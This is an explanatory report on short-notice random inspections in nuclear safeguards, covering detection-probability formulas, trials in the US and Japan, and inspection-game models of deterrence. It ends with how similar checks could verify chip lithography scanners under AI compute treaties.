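Staff had to declare each assembly promptly, because inspectors could never have inspected one that left before it was declared. For assemblies produced after February, about 80 percent of the entries came one day after the event, and about 15 percent came three days after it because of a weekend. Only about ten assemblies, 1 percent of the total, had a birth declaration on the day they were packed.

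Inspectors made eight unannounced visits. According to the 1995 paper *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification*, they usually came straight from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office. Each visit followed the same steps:

1. The inspectors asked the plant for its own inventory list, which took staff about an hour and a quarter to produce.
2. They broke the seal on the computer's box, copied the entries made since the previous visit and sealed the box again.
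3. Software on a portable computer combined those entries with the inventory from the previous visit and picked out the items still within their residence time.
4. The inspectors drew a random sample of these items, went to the storage areas with an escort, counted and identified what they found, and sealed the items they had chosen.
5. They carried out most of the measurements on the second or third day.

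Inspectors took an average of about three hours after arrival to identify the assemblies for verification, excluding visits when they put this off until the second day. That is little time to build a convincing dummy, but it may be enough to move an assembly.

About 24 of the roughly 160 assemblies in storage at each visit were still within the planned residence time. Inspectors checked the tags of these 24, and sometimes their serial numbers. They then tested about three for gamma radiation (an attributes test) and measured about two with a neutron collar, which surrounds the assembly and estimates how much uranium-235 it contains.

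Leaving out the other 136 made sense because the operator decided how long each assembly stayed beyond the planned time. A sample from the whole store would have consisted mostly of assemblies the operator had chosen to keep. Restricting the sample to the agreed period gives quickly shipped assemblies the same chance of selection as slow ones, provided they stay for the whole period.

Many assemblies did not stay in store for the planned time, which was seven days until the end of June and four days in July and August, because the plant's operational needs often came first. Of the assemblies that workers packed during the test, about 1.5 percent had been in store for one day, about 20 percent for four days or fewer and about 40 percent for seven days or fewer. Others stayed much longer. With 160 assemblies in store and a little over five arriving each day, the average stay must have been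 about a month.

### How much of the output could inspectors have seen?

March to August has 184 days. If an assembly stays for seven of them, one randomly timed visit has a 7/184 chance of finding it there. For eight independent visits, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 7/184)^8 = 0.27

About 27 percent of the output would therefore have been in storage during at least one visit, or 16 percent with a four-day residence time. These estimates agree well with the number of assemblies that inspectors identified. Eight visits with 24 eligible assemblies each make 192, or 19 percent of 1,000. Inspectors measured at most 40 assemblies, or 4 percent.

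Eight scheduled visits, each at least a week apart, would have exposed slightly more of the output (8 × 7/184, or 30 percent) because no two visits could catch the same assembly. But the operator would have known which 30 percent. A state that planned around the schedule could divert fuel in the gaps between visits, and the visits would have no chance of detecting it. Fishbone and colleagues argue that random visits are considerably more effective than the same number of scheduled visits that leave gaps, even if the detection probability is small.

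The test showed that a large plant can make daily declarations and that inspectors can arrive without warning, then find and check the right assemblies within a few days. Fishbone and colleagues concluded that both the visits and the mailbox were feasible and practical. Their aim was to test procedures, and their preliminary results did not include a detection probability. The test also did not show how well the system would work against an operator trying to defeat it. Westinghouse was a willing partner, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper. The inspectors also had to examine source documents and question staff to resolve discrepancies, which arose from data errors, software limitations, inaccessible items and the constant movement of material through the plant.

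The missed residence times would matter more in a hostile setting than they did in Columbia. If a few assemblies normally leave after one day, a state can make sure its dummies are among them. A dummy that stayed for one day would have had only a 4 percent chance of being in storage during any of the eight visits. An inspectorate would have to treat early departures as violations, or at least investigate them, and the plant would lose some of the flexibility it needed in 1993.

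### Two ways to calculate the detection probability

Boyer and colleagues set out two formulas for deciding how many visits to make and how long to hold the items. They applied both to cylinders at an enrichment plant, but the formulas work for any flow of items. The first comes from Gordon and Sanborn. With the letters changed to avoid confusion with the sample-size formula, it is

detection probability = g × k × (F/365) × whole part of [(R + (D − 1) × F + V)/F + 1]

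Here k is the number of visits a year. R is the residence time, V the length of a visit and F the time to fill or empty one cylinder, all in days. D is the goal number, counted in cylinders. The factor g is the chance that inspectors select a falsified cylinder if one is on site.

The expression in square brackets is how long the evidence is available. If a state falsifies D cylinders in a row, the last one is ready (D − 1) × F days after the first and then stays for R days. The length of the visit adds a little more time, because a cylinder can arrive while the inspectors are still there. The formula counts this period in whole filling times. Multiplying the period by k/365 gives the average number of visits that coincide with the evidence, and multiplying by g allows for the chance that inspectors pick the wrong cylinders.

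Suppose one cylinder holds a significant quantity, so D is 1, and the plant fills one every four days. With a residence time of 20 days and ten visits of three days each, the bracket is 23/4 + 1 = 6.75, which rounds down to 6, so the evidence lasts 24 days. The average number of coinciding visits is 10 × 24/365 = 0.66, and g has to be 0.76 for a detection probability of 50 percent. About five cylinders are in store at a time, so inspectors would have to check four at each visit. In most of Boyer and colleagues' calculations, g was between 0.6 and 0.8.

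The result is an average number of detections, which is close to a probability only when it is small. In the example, 21 visits a year would give 105 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

The second formula is from Nishimura, who developed it at the Japanese company Nuclear Fuel Industries in 2004. If a measurement always recognises a falsified item, it is

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p × n/m)^(m × k)

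where p is the share of the year's items that are false, m the number in store at any time, n the number that inspectors check at each visit and k again the number of visits. Each item in store has a chance p of being false and a chance n/m of being checked, and over the year inspectors encounter m × k items. Nishimura's full version has another factor, q, for the identification probability. Boyer and colleagues set it to 1. The version they printed is valid only for that value, because with a lower q it gives a higher detection probability.

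If a fuel plant makes 2,000 assemblies a year and a state has to falsify five of them, p is 0.0025. If each assembly stays in store for 14 days, about 77 are there at any time. With 14 visits a year and 20 checks at each, or 280 checks in total, the formula gives a detection probability of 50 percent. If all 2,000 assemblies stood in one hall, the IAEA's sample-size formula would require 259 checks for the same probability, so spreading the sample over random visits requires only about 8 percent more checks.

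The same formula gives a worse result for the Westinghouse test. If a state had replaced five of the 1,000 assemblies with dummies on random dates, about 40 measurements would have had an 18 percent chance of including a dummy. Checking tags would not have helped much, because a dummy can carry a tag.

### Why the timing of a diversion matters

Nishimura's formula seems to make the residence time almost irrelevant. Halving it halves the number of assemblies in store, but 20 checks then cover twice the share, and the two effects cancel out. That is true only if the false assemblies are spread over the year. A state that knows the rules could produce all five on the same day and hope that no visit falls within their residence time. For 14 visits with 20 checks each, ignoring the length of the visits, the results are:

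| Residence time | Assemblies in store | Detection probability, false assemblies spread over the year | Detection probability, all five finished on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 38 | 50% | 23% |
| 14 days | 77 | 50% | 35% |
| 30 days | 164 | 50% | 43% |

With 14 visits and a 14-day residence time, there is only a 42 percent chance that any visit falls within the right two weeks, so the detection probability cannot exceed 42 percent even if inspectors measure all 77 assemblies every time. To reach 50 percent, they would need 18 visits or an 18-day residence time, and would have to measure every assembly in store.

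Gordon and Sanborn's formula is the better guide here because it treats the falsified items as an unbroken run. Boyer and colleagues were reassured to find that the two methods gave similar results for their enrichment plant, but the agreement may be partly due to the size of the cylinders. When one or two cylinders hold a significant quantity, a state needs to falsify only those, so it has little to bunch together. Fuel assemblies are smaller, so a state would have to falsify more of them, and an inspectorate that relied on Nishimura's formula alone could overestimate its chances of detection.

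### More visits or a longer hold

An inspectorate can compensate for fewer visits with a longer residence time. Boyer and colleagues compared four combinations of visit numbers and residence time for a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (the standard measure of enrichment effort), each designed for a detection probability of about 50 percent. The last column below simplifies Gordon and Sanborn's calculation for a single falsified cylinder to k × (R + V)/365 by leaving out the filling time.

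| Visits per year | Residence time | Length of visit | Inspection days per year | Average number of visits that find a given cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 days | 5 days | 30 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 20 days | 3 days | 30 | 0.63 |
| 14 | 14 days | 3 days | 42 | 0.65 |
| 18 | 11 days | 2 days | 36 | 0.64 |

The four combinations can reach the same detection probability because the last column barely changes, but they place different burdens on the IAEA and the operator. With six visits, the IAEA saves on travel, but the operator has to store a month's production. The operator can ship after 11 days if inspectors make 18 visits, which is three times as much travel. Boyer and colleagues judged that 10 to 14 visits would be tolerable for both.

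They saw another benefit for operators in the 14-day hold. Under the existing 30-day system, the agency had sometimes made extra trips at an operator's request so that a shipment could leave on time, and a shorter hold might make those trips unnecessary. Both formulas required more non-destructive measurements than the existing system, but about the same number of samples for laboratory analysis, which take longer to collect and cost more. The additional measurements would therefore not take inspectors much more time.

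### Why the IAEA calls this "100% verification coverage"

The IAEA's glossary describes SNRIs as part of an approach that provides "100% verification coverage" of domestic transfers of nuclear material. The phrase makes sense if coverage refers to the items that could end up in the sample, since inspectors may measure only a few percent of the assemblies. In the Westinghouse test, inspectors measured at most 4 percent of the output and saw about 19 percent, but the method was supposed to give every assembly a chance of selection. According to the 1995 paper on the test, inspectors can then draw a statistical conclusion about an entire stratum, even though they were absent when the plant received or produced many of the items.

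Full coverage therefore does not measure how likely inspectors are to detect a diversion. If a plant gets one random visit a year and each assembly stays there for one day, it could have 100 percent coverage in this sense, but inspectors would have about a 0.3 percent chance of finding any particular assembly.

The glossary also mentions "borrowing", in which a state removes material from one plant and, when inspectors are due, fills the gap with material from another. If inspectors visit the two plants on different dates, they count the same material twice. Traditionally, inspectors visit both plants at the same time, which takes many inspectors. At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA may replace these simultaneous inspections with SNRIs. A state can't borrow material in time for a visit it doesn't expect, and the daily declarations commit it to what each plant holds before it knows where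 inspectors will go.

### From trials to normal practice

Japan was an early adopter of SNRIs. Osabe and Okamura's *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant* traces the decision to the IAEA's experiences in Iraq and North Korea, which led to a search for stronger and more efficient safeguards. One resulting recommendation was to use SNRIs at plants that make low-enriched fuel. The Japanese government, the IAEA and the fuel maker Japan Nuclear Fuel then worked together to introduce them at the company's plant. Osabe, who worked for the company, and Okamura hoped that SNRIs, if implemented ideally, would make safeguards more effective and reduce the number of interim inspections.

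The IAEA also used the mailbox outside fuel fabrication. From December 1997 to July 1998, it verified the dilution of highly enriched uranium at an American enrichment plant. The operator recorded in a sealed computer how much each cylinder weighed and when it was connected to the process, and kept each cylinder connected for an agreed period. Inspectors came at short notice on random dates. A later trial at an enrichment plant in Gronau, Germany, showed that a similar system could work there.

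By 2017, short-notice random inspections had become typical for verifying receipts at plants that work with depleted, natural or low-enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Fuel Fabrication Plants*. The operator normally reports receipts and shipments on the day they happen and keeps new material for an agreed minimum time before using it. The mailbox can now be an e-mail address that the IAEA controls, instead of having to be a computer in a metal box. When inspectors arrive, they tell the operator which items they have selected. They can determine the total amount of uranium-235 in an assembly by combining a neutron collar reading with a measurement of the length that contains uranium.

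SNRIs supplement the annual inventory check. Inspectors use them, or other interim inspections, to follow material that moves between annual checks. The IAEA's guide advises designers of new plants to provide enough separate storage for items waiting for a possible inspection. In the example with 2,000 assemblies a year, a 14-day hold would require space for 77 assemblies, with room for inspectors to read the tags and use their instruments.

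Public figures give only a rough idea of the effort involved. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2025* lists 336 person-days of national inspections at six facilities in the fuel fabrication category, up from 284 the year before. That averages 56 person-days per facility, although the uranium stocks listed in the same document indicate that the category also includes enrichment. The figures exclude the IAEA's inspectors and do not separate SNRIs from other visits, so they cannot show whether SNRIs reduced the number of interim inspections, as Osabe and Okamura had hoped.

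## How do random interim inspections spread visits over sites and time?

Items at a reactor or a spent fuel store stay longer than those at a fuel plant, which leave within days, so a later visit can still reveal a loss. The IAEA still wants to find the loss soon, and Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, give three months as the time limit for spent fuel. Inspectors traditionally met such limits with fixed visits between the annual inventory checks. Random interim inspections replace those with visits on random dates, either at every site or at a random selection of sites. Fishbone, in *International Safeguards*, described the selective version as making entire inspection visits only some of the time, on a random basis.

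The idea arose in the 1980s because the IAEA had more and more sites to inspect on a fixed budget. As Sanborn and Lu recount, Gruemm suggested in 1984 that inspectors could pick at random which of a state's similar reactors to visit. Three years later, Petit estimated that the agency would have to safeguard twice as much material per inspector-day. He thought this would be impossible if every similar site got the same routine inspections.

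Lecture slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) show that routine inspections of light-water reactors, the most common type, eventually fell from four a year to one in states with an additional protocol. This agreement gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The slides put the eventual saving at 5 percent of costs, after some early years in which the agency needs more staff. But an operator that expects only one visit a year, on a known date, can plan around it, and the possibility of a random interim visit makes that harder.

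### The legal basis

Low-enriched uranium plants normally get a week's notice of an inspection, but sites with plutonium or with uranium enriched to more than 5 percent can get as little as 24 hours, according to the IAEA glossary. As an exception, paragraph 84 of the standard safeguards agreement lets the agency carry out some routine inspections without notice as a supplementary measure, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling".

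The exception has limits. Inspectors have to take the operator's plans into account and minimize practical difficulties. Whenever practicable, the agency also has to tell the state periodically in which general periods it expects to make announced and unannounced visits. These periods have to be long for the visits to remain a surprise, because if the agency named a single month, the state would know that it was safe from visits in the other eleven. The agreement also lets a state ask for consultations if it thinks inspections are unduly concentrated on particular sites, and a random draw can easily give that impression.

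### What is public about rates, notice and savings

Some of the most detailed published figures come from a three-year trial in Japan (Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues, *The site approach*). It began in 2008 at JNC-1, a complex in Tokai that reprocesses spent fuel and makes plutonium fuel. The site's planners divided it into "sectors", each containing one kind of material, even where that material was in several buildings. Inspectors chose both the time and the sector at random and got access within about two hours. The IAEA planned an average of 30 to 36 such inspections a year. Instruments at the sector boundaries measured most of the material that moved between sectors, so the random visits only had to check what stayed inside.

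National inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's, spent about 30 percent fewer person-days at JNC-1 than before, although two of them had to stand by for surprise visits. Kikuchi and colleagues thought the IAEA might save a similar amount but gave no figure. At two other Japanese sites, JNC-2 and JNC-4, which include the Joyo and Monju fast reactors, the plan was an annual inventory check plus random interim inspections at two hours' or two days' notice. Those arrangements were too new for figures on savings.

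Finland also needs fewer inspections than it used to. Its nuclear regulator, STUK, reported about 25 days of international inspections a year in 2017, the same figure it gave for 2014, and described this as a significant reduction under the approach in force since 2008. That approach changed more than the timing of visits, so the reduction cannot be credited to randomness alone. Similarly, the 2002 guidelines that Kikuchi and colleagues summarise allowed fewer checks in states where the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared material or activities, but did not list fewer checks as a purpose of unpredictable visits.

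A survey of 13 countries, *Implementation of Safeguards Inspection Regimes in Euratom Member States* (Calvez, Bon Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), found no logical pattern in how countries used unannounced and short-notice inspections or in the effects on workload. It reports that inspections became less frequent in Finland after these visits began, and in Belgium after a pilot of unannounced visits in 2016–2017. At French power reactors, inspection effort rose by about 60 percent after 2013, when Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, introduced its own unannounced visits.

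Euratom has more freedom than the IAEA because its treaty requires no notice of inspections. But Anne-Friederike Mildenstein writes in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026) that most Euratom inspections are planned, because diverting material from many installations, such as power reactors, is technically difficult. Euratom's reports list 82 inspections for 2020 and 62 for 2021 that were unannounced or came with at most 48 hours' notice.

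In a four-year trial in Canada in the 1980s, the IAEA saved effort in a different way. It checked the inventories of four uranium plants and many reactors at nearly the same time, so it did not have to verify shipments between them. It made unannounced visits where the dates could not be matched. Sanborn and Lu report that the simultaneous checks took 8 extra inspection days a year, while verifying the shipments would have taken 250 to 1,000.

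The IAEA does not routinely publish the chance that a given power reactor gets a random interim visit in a given year, which would be the most useful number for comparing these systems. Its glossary explains how to calculate such a chance but gives no actual rates.

### Which site, and when

A random interim inspection can involve two draws, one for the site and one for the date. Suppose a state has ten similar reactors and inspectors visit five of them a year, each on a random date. A given reactor has a 50 percent chance of a visit. If the evidence of a violation lasts 73 days, a fifth of the year, a visit has a 20 percent chance of falling within that period. The chance that inspectors visit the reactor while the evidence is still there is therefore 20 percent of 50 percent, or 10 percent.

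The two chances call for different remedies. If a state removes a spent fuel assembly in January and never puts it back, an inspection on nearly any later date could find it missing, so only the choice of site matters. If the evidence disappears within a day, inspectors could visit all ten reactors once a year and still have almost no chance of seeing it.

Visiting only some of the sites can make sense because each visit takes a fixed amount of effort, however much is inspected. Sanborn and Lu summarise a 1988 study by Markin of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which found that choosing sites at random can raise the detection probability for the same total effort if inspectors spend time on travel or on setting up instruments. Visiting every site and varying the amount of work at random does not have this advantage.

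For example, suppose inspectors have 40 person-days for ten sites, travel and preparation take two person-days per visit, and each person-day of inspection adds 10 percentage points to the chance of finding a violation at that site. If they visit all ten sites, they have four person-days per site, two of them for inspection, so the detection probability is 20 percent. If they visit five sites chosen at random, they have eight person-days per site, six of them for inspection, so they have a 60 percent chance of finding a violation at a site they visit. Each site has a 50 percent chance of being visited, so the overall detection probability is 30 percent.

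Specialists who met at the IAEA in 1991 accepted the technical case for random selection but listed several practical problems. The agency would have to keep its plans confidential, and the system might affect inspectors' morale. It was also unclear how the agency should report on a site that was not selected, which is a problem because member states expect it to say whether each site met its inspection goals.

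### How many visits does it take?

The number of visits needed at one site depends on how long the evidence lasts. The calculation for the eight Westinghouse visits works for any kind of evidence. If inspectors draw r dates independently from T₀ possible days, and the evidence is there on T of those days, one visit misses it with a chance of 1 − T/T₀ and all r visits miss it with a chance of (1 − T/T₀)^r. The chance that at least one visit coincides with the evidence is therefore

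P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)^r

The detection probability is the same if inspectors always recognise the evidence.

Boyer and colleagues at Brookhaven applied the formula to an enrichment plant that processes undeclared uranium. The operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20 percent and uses the hidden part to produce 4.08 kg of uranium-235 a day in low-enriched uranium. Producing a significant quantity, 75 kg, takes 18.4 days, which they round up to 19. Throughout that time, inspectors could find undeclared cylinders connected to the plant. The operator would not take this risk during the 14-day annual inventory check, so 351 possible days remain.

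The detection probability is 1 − (332/351)^12, or 49 percent, with 12 visits a year and 51 percent with 13, so the IAEA would need 13 to reach its goal of 50 percent. The plants of that time already had as many as 17 to 21 visits a year, but according to Boyer and colleagues, those visits could not detect this kind of production. To detect it, inspectors would have to compare the connected cylinders with the operator's mailbox declarations.

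The result depends heavily on how fast the operator works. If the rest of the example stays the same, the numbers are:

| Hidden production as a share of capacity | Days to produce 75 kg | Visits for 50% | Visits for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 | 7 | 21 |
| 20% | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| 40% | 10 | 24 | 80 |

An operator that hides more of its capacity finishes sooner and leaves inspectors less time to find the cylinders. It may also be easier to notice for other reasons, such as needing more undeclared uranium each day, but the formula does not account for this.

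Inspectors may also overlook undeclared cylinders that are present. If they recognise the cylinders only half the time, independently on each visit, 13 visits give a detection probability of 30 percent instead of 51 percent. They would need 26 visits to exceed 50 percent.

The formula can include the choice of site as well. If each visit goes to the right site with a chance s, the detection probability becomes

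P = 1 − (1 − s × T/T₀)^r

Suppose a complex like JNC-1 had six sectors and inspectors made 33 random visits a year, each to one sector. Evidence that lasted 30 days in one of the sectors would have a 37 percent chance of being present during a visit to that sector. If inspectors checked all six sectors on every visit, the chance would be 94 percent, but they would have six times as much to check.

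### Why predictable visits fail

If inspectors made the 13 visits to the enrichment plant on fixed dates, they would come every 27 days. The operator could connect the undeclared cylinders after one visit, finish in 19 days and remove them a week before the next, so the detection probability would be zero.

More frequent fixed visits may not help. With weekly visits, the operator could remove the cylinders each time and produce the 75 kg in four shorter runs. It would lose some time but would still avoid detection, provided it could clear away the evidence before each visit. Splitting the work does not help the operator against independent random visits, because the formula counts all days with evidence, consecutive or not.

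Fixed visits work much better when the operator cannot remove the evidence. A state that has cut up a spent fuel assembly to extract its plutonium can't restore the assembly before an inspection. If inspectors come every three months and their checks would reveal the loss, they will find it within three months. A state that knows the schedule can only choose how much of that time it has before the next visit.

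Random dates can become predictable too. If the IAEA always made exactly 13 visits a year, the operator of the enrichment plant could count them. There is a 49 percent chance that all 13 would take place before the last 19 of the 351 days, and the operator could then use those 19 days to produce its 75 kg with no risk of an inspection. In other years, it could obey the rules and try again later. The 51 percent in Boyer and colleagues' example therefore applies only to an operator that picks its dates without watching the inspectors.

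The agency can prevent this by holding a separate draw every day, with a 1 in 27 chance of a visit. It would still average 13 visits a year, and the chance of at least one visit in any 19 days would be 51 percent, no matter how many inspections had already taken place. But the number of visits would vary, usually between 6 and 20 a year. An agency with many such sites could cope with this more easily, because busy periods at some would tend to coincide with quiet ones at others.

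### What if the violator can wait?

Mathematicians model this contest as an *inspection game*, in which the inspector and the violator each choose their best plan, expecting the other to do the same. Much of this research concerns how long a violation goes undetected, rather than whether inspectors ever detect it. Detection time is a suitable measure for reactors and spent fuel stores, where a loss will still be visible at the next inspection.

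In 1991, Canty and Avenhaus studied a site such as a spent fuel pond, where an inspector might choose 4 of 12 monthly opportunities to visit. Sanborn and Lu report that Canty and Avenhaus found random visits can detect violations sooner, on average, than evenly spaced ones. The advantage can be large even with a single visit between two annual inventory checks. If that visit is always at midyear, a violator can have six months before detection. The best random plan reduces this to an average of at most 4.4 months, whatever starting date the violator chooses in advance. Under this plan, inspectors draw the visit date from the first 7.6 months, with later dates more likely than earlier ones.

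Canty and Avenhaus assumed that the violator chooses a date before the year begins. Sanborn dropped that assumption in 1992 and found that a wide class of random plans did no better on average than evenly spaced visits.

Suppose inspectors make one interim visit, on average m months after the annual inventory check. A violator who starts right after the inventory check has an average of m months before detection. One who waits and starts right after the visit has an average of 12 − m months until the next inventory check. These averages add up to 12, so at least one must be six months or more, however inspectors draw the date. The same reasoning applies to more visits. Three interim visits divide the year into four gaps, so the longest average gap is at least three months.

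*On the Distribution of Unannounced Interim Inspections in Time*, a 2009 study from a joint project of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and the Universität der Bundeswehr München, uses a similar model for nuclear sites in the European Union. The operator decides at the beginning of the year whether to start a violation immediately. As long as it has not started one, it decides again after each inspection. The study determines the best inspection strategies and the expected detection times, and examines the trade-off between the number of visits and the chance that a visit misses a violation.

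As a simplified example of that trade-off, suppose the annual inventory check always reveals a violation, but an interim visit misses it half the time. With one interim visit, the best average date is four months after the inventory check, rather than six, because a violation that the visit misses continues until the end of the year. A violation then lasts eight months on average before detection, whether the violator starts immediately or waits. With two such visits, after three and six months, the average falls to six months, the same as with one visit that never misses.

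By this measure, random timing has no advantage over a fixed schedule if the violator can wait and the evidence remains. It has an advantage if the aim is to detect a violation within a set time and the agency cannot inspect that often. In that case, Sanborn and Lu say the best plan is to divide the year into periods of that length and give each the same fixed probability of an inspection at its end. If each three-month period had a one-in-three chance of ending with an inspection of a reactor, a diversion in any period would have a one-in-three chance of timely detection. Because each draw would be independent, waiting would not help a violator predict the next inspection.

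### How likely must detection be to deter a state?

A simple inspection game shows what detection probability would deter a violation. Suppose a state gains G if it breaks the rules undetected and pays a penalty L if inspectors catch it. If it obeys the rules, it neither gains nor loses. With a detection probability of P, the average result of a violation is

(1 − P) × G − P × L

The state does better by obeying the rules if this is negative, which means that

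P > G/(G + L)

If the penalty equals the gain, the detection probability has to be above 50 percent to deter a state. At the IAEA's low verification level of 20 percent, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain, while at the high level of 90 percent, just over a ninth of the gain would be enough. The 13 visits in the enrichment example would deter a state if the penalty at least equalled the gain. If inspectors recognised the cylinders only half the time, the penalty would have to be more than 2.3 times the gain.

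The threshold also affects how inspectors should divide visits among sites. A state will choose the site and time where a violation has the best prospects, so a high average detection probability is not much use if the probability at one site is very low. Sites where a violation would bring a larger gain need a higher probability. If the penalty is the same everywhere, the threshold is 20 percent at a site where the penalty is four times the gain and 50 percent at a site where the two are equal. Giving both sites the same number of visits could protect the first more than necessary and the second too little.

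The calculation assumes that a state loses its gain when inspectors catch it. If detection comes too late, the state may keep the gain and still face the penalty. The condition for deterrence then becomes P > G/L. With a penalty twice as large as the gain, the threshold rises from 33 to 50 percent. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even certain detection will not deter the state. Inspectors therefore have to detect a violation early enough for other countries to respond.

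The main objection to such models is that nobody can measure G and L. A government might value a secret weapons programme for reasons it would never reveal, and its rivals could not be sure how other countries would respond to a violation. Officials in the same government might also disagree about both. A precise threshold would therefore be misleading, and the IAEA's 50 percent goal does not prove that a state would be deterred.

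Inspectors can still use the model to compare plans without knowing the gain or the penalty. If one plan gives a higher detection probability than another at every site, even when the violator chooses the best time, it will deter every state that the other plan would, and perhaps more. The 13 fixed visits to the enrichment plant are worse than 13 random ones whatever the gain and penalty. The comparison is harder when one plan is better at some sites and worse at others, or detects fewer violations but sooner. Inspectors then have to judge which violations would be most tempting and how quickly they need to detect them.

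## What could an inspector check on a scanner, and how long would the evidence last?

Evidence of a violation involving a scanner could last from a few minutes to most of a year. A state could remove the scanner from its declared fab, leave a dummy or a stripped machine in its place, or keep the scanner where it is and print undeclared chips.

Researchers have proposed inspections that would cover parts of this. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical system in which advanced fabs report their chipmaking machines as well as their chips, and inspectors look for undeclared machines and monitor the exits. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to check that they make no more than a permitted number of chips, or that they make only authorised designs. According to *How to Catch a GPU*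 (2026), tracking the machines as well as the chips would become more useful as an agreement covered smaller amounts of computing power.

### Has the scanner left the fab?

Inspectors can detect a missing scanner by going to its declared location and checking whether a machine with the right serial number is there. *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (Schneider, Fist and Heim, 2023) says that the US export-control agency has historically checked whether the registered owners of lithography machines still had them, and proposes doing the same for a random sample of AI chips. In China, such inspections require the state's permission, according to IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, so they can hardly come as a surprise.

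Inspectors may not need to arrive quickly, because a scanner takes so long to move. Intel began shipping an EUV scanner in parts from Oregon to Ireland in December 2021, and workers had fully assembled it by the following April, according to TechPowerUp (2022). Engineers Ireland's *Intel's eagle has landed* describes a shipment that used four Boeing 747s and more than 35 trucks, with pieces weighing up to 15 tonnes. The building took 18 months to design and build. More than 100 ASML staff helped set up the machine, which first produced light later in 2022, Intel reported.

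The newest EUV machines are no quicker to install. ASML had shipped its first high-aperture production scanner by 23 July 2025 (van Gerven, *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner*, 2025), and Intel had finished testing it by 16 December (van Gerven, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*). Tom's Hardware's *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever* put installation of an earlier research model at about six months for 250 engineers, not including calibration.

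If each move takes four months, an EUV scanner that leaves a fab and later returns is out of service there for at least eight months. Immersion scanners are simpler. ASML's *Customer support* page lists a relocation service for customers' machines but doesn't give a duration. One month per move is a reasonable assumption, so an immersion scanner would be out of service for at least two months. A state could save time by putting a scanner back without getting it to work, but the scanner would then pass only a check that it was present and would fail a printing test.

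These times are too long for a fab to borrow a scanner from another fab just before a visit, a tactic that worries inspectors at fuel plants. They also give inspectors time to respond. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that it takes over a year from the delivery of a scanner until chips from a new production line reach the shops. A secret fab wouldn't need to sell its chips in shops, but it would still have to get hundreds of process steps working. An annual check would probably reveal that a scanner was missing before the fab had made many chips.

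For EUV scanners, the manufacturer may notice a removal much sooner. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* describes an internal ASML presentation, first reported by Bloomberg. According to the presentation, the scanners communicate with ASML continuously, so the company can detect interruptions, and customers cannot dismantle, transport and reinstall one without its help. The presentation lists 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired. Half of the shipments planned for 2026 are still to come, which suggests that about 345 will be in operation at the end of the year. The central value of 400 used in the calculations is therefore probably too high, although the uncertainty about immersion machines is much larger.

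ASML prepared this count because of an allegation that an EUV scanner might have reached China. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised the concern with the company. According to Shah, Dey and Peverieri's *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one. American officials had published no evidence by July. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that people briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" but "not unfounded". It also reports that many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, though some believed that components might have.

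The dispute was hard to settle partly because the register belonged to the company under suspicion. An inspectorate with its own list could have compared each entry with a machine on a factory floor. This check would have answered the question about complete ASML scanners, but not the one about components.

### Is it the right machine, and does it work?

A state that expects such a check could replace the scanner with an empty housing that carries a copied serial plate, which would be a gross defect in the IAEA's terms. It could also leave the genuine scanner in place but remove its laser or lens. That would be closer to a partial defect, and the missing parts could help the state build or repair an undeclared machine.

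Inspectors would therefore also want to identify the major parts. Advertisements for used machines include some of the necessary information. One on the trading site Moov, for an immersion scanner built in 2008, lists the software version, laser model, lens type and the laser's remaining lifetime (95.1 percent). An inspectorate could record these details and serial numbers at its first visit, then check some of them later. This is only a proposal, but the checks would need little new technology.

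Honest fabs also replace scanner parts. ASML's *Revitalization through refurbishment* explains that the company buys back older DUV scanners and reconditions the whole machine or individual parts before reselling them. A lens with an unexpected serial number could therefore indicate tampering or ordinary maintenance. Inspectors could tell the difference only if the fab had reported the replacement before it knew about the visit.

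The best evidence that a scanner is complete is that it can print. ASML tests most systems before shipping them and again after installation, so the procedures for a thorough test already exist. Inspectors could ask for a much shorter test, in which the scanner exposes a test wafer and they measure the pattern. The fab's operator would object to the interruption, since ASML says downtime can cost a customer thousands of euros per minute. At €2,000 a minute, an hour-long test would cost €120,000. It would be cheaper for inspectors to watch the scanner expose the fab's own wafers and then measure one of them.

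Either test would identify a dummy almost every time. A scanner that is down for maintenance would also fail, so inspectors would need to come back or at least compare the fault with the service records. Fedasiuk and Torres write in the American Enterprise Institute report on immersion scanners in China that these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. ASML's engineers could tell inspectors which machines they had serviced. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would restrict this servicing in China. That might slow Chinese chip production, but inspectors would also lose an independent source of evidence.

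An operator could refit a stripped scanner much sooner than it could bring back a missing one. ASML can deliver over 99 percent of requested parts within 24 hours, which suggests ordinary repairs can be quick. A laser or a lens would take longer to install and align. We assume two weeks to replace a major part, though some could take only a few days.

### Is the scanner printing undeclared chips?

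A scanner looks the same whichever chips it prints, so inspectors would check for misuse by looking inside it, in particular at whether the mask and wafers match the fab's declared production. According to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, notes to a draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, AI chips are easy to distinguish from smartphone chips made with the same processes because they have a lot of high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. But chipmakers attach the memory during packaging, so inspectors in a fab would have to recognise an AI chip from the mask or a half-finished wafer, and chipmakers guard those designs closely.

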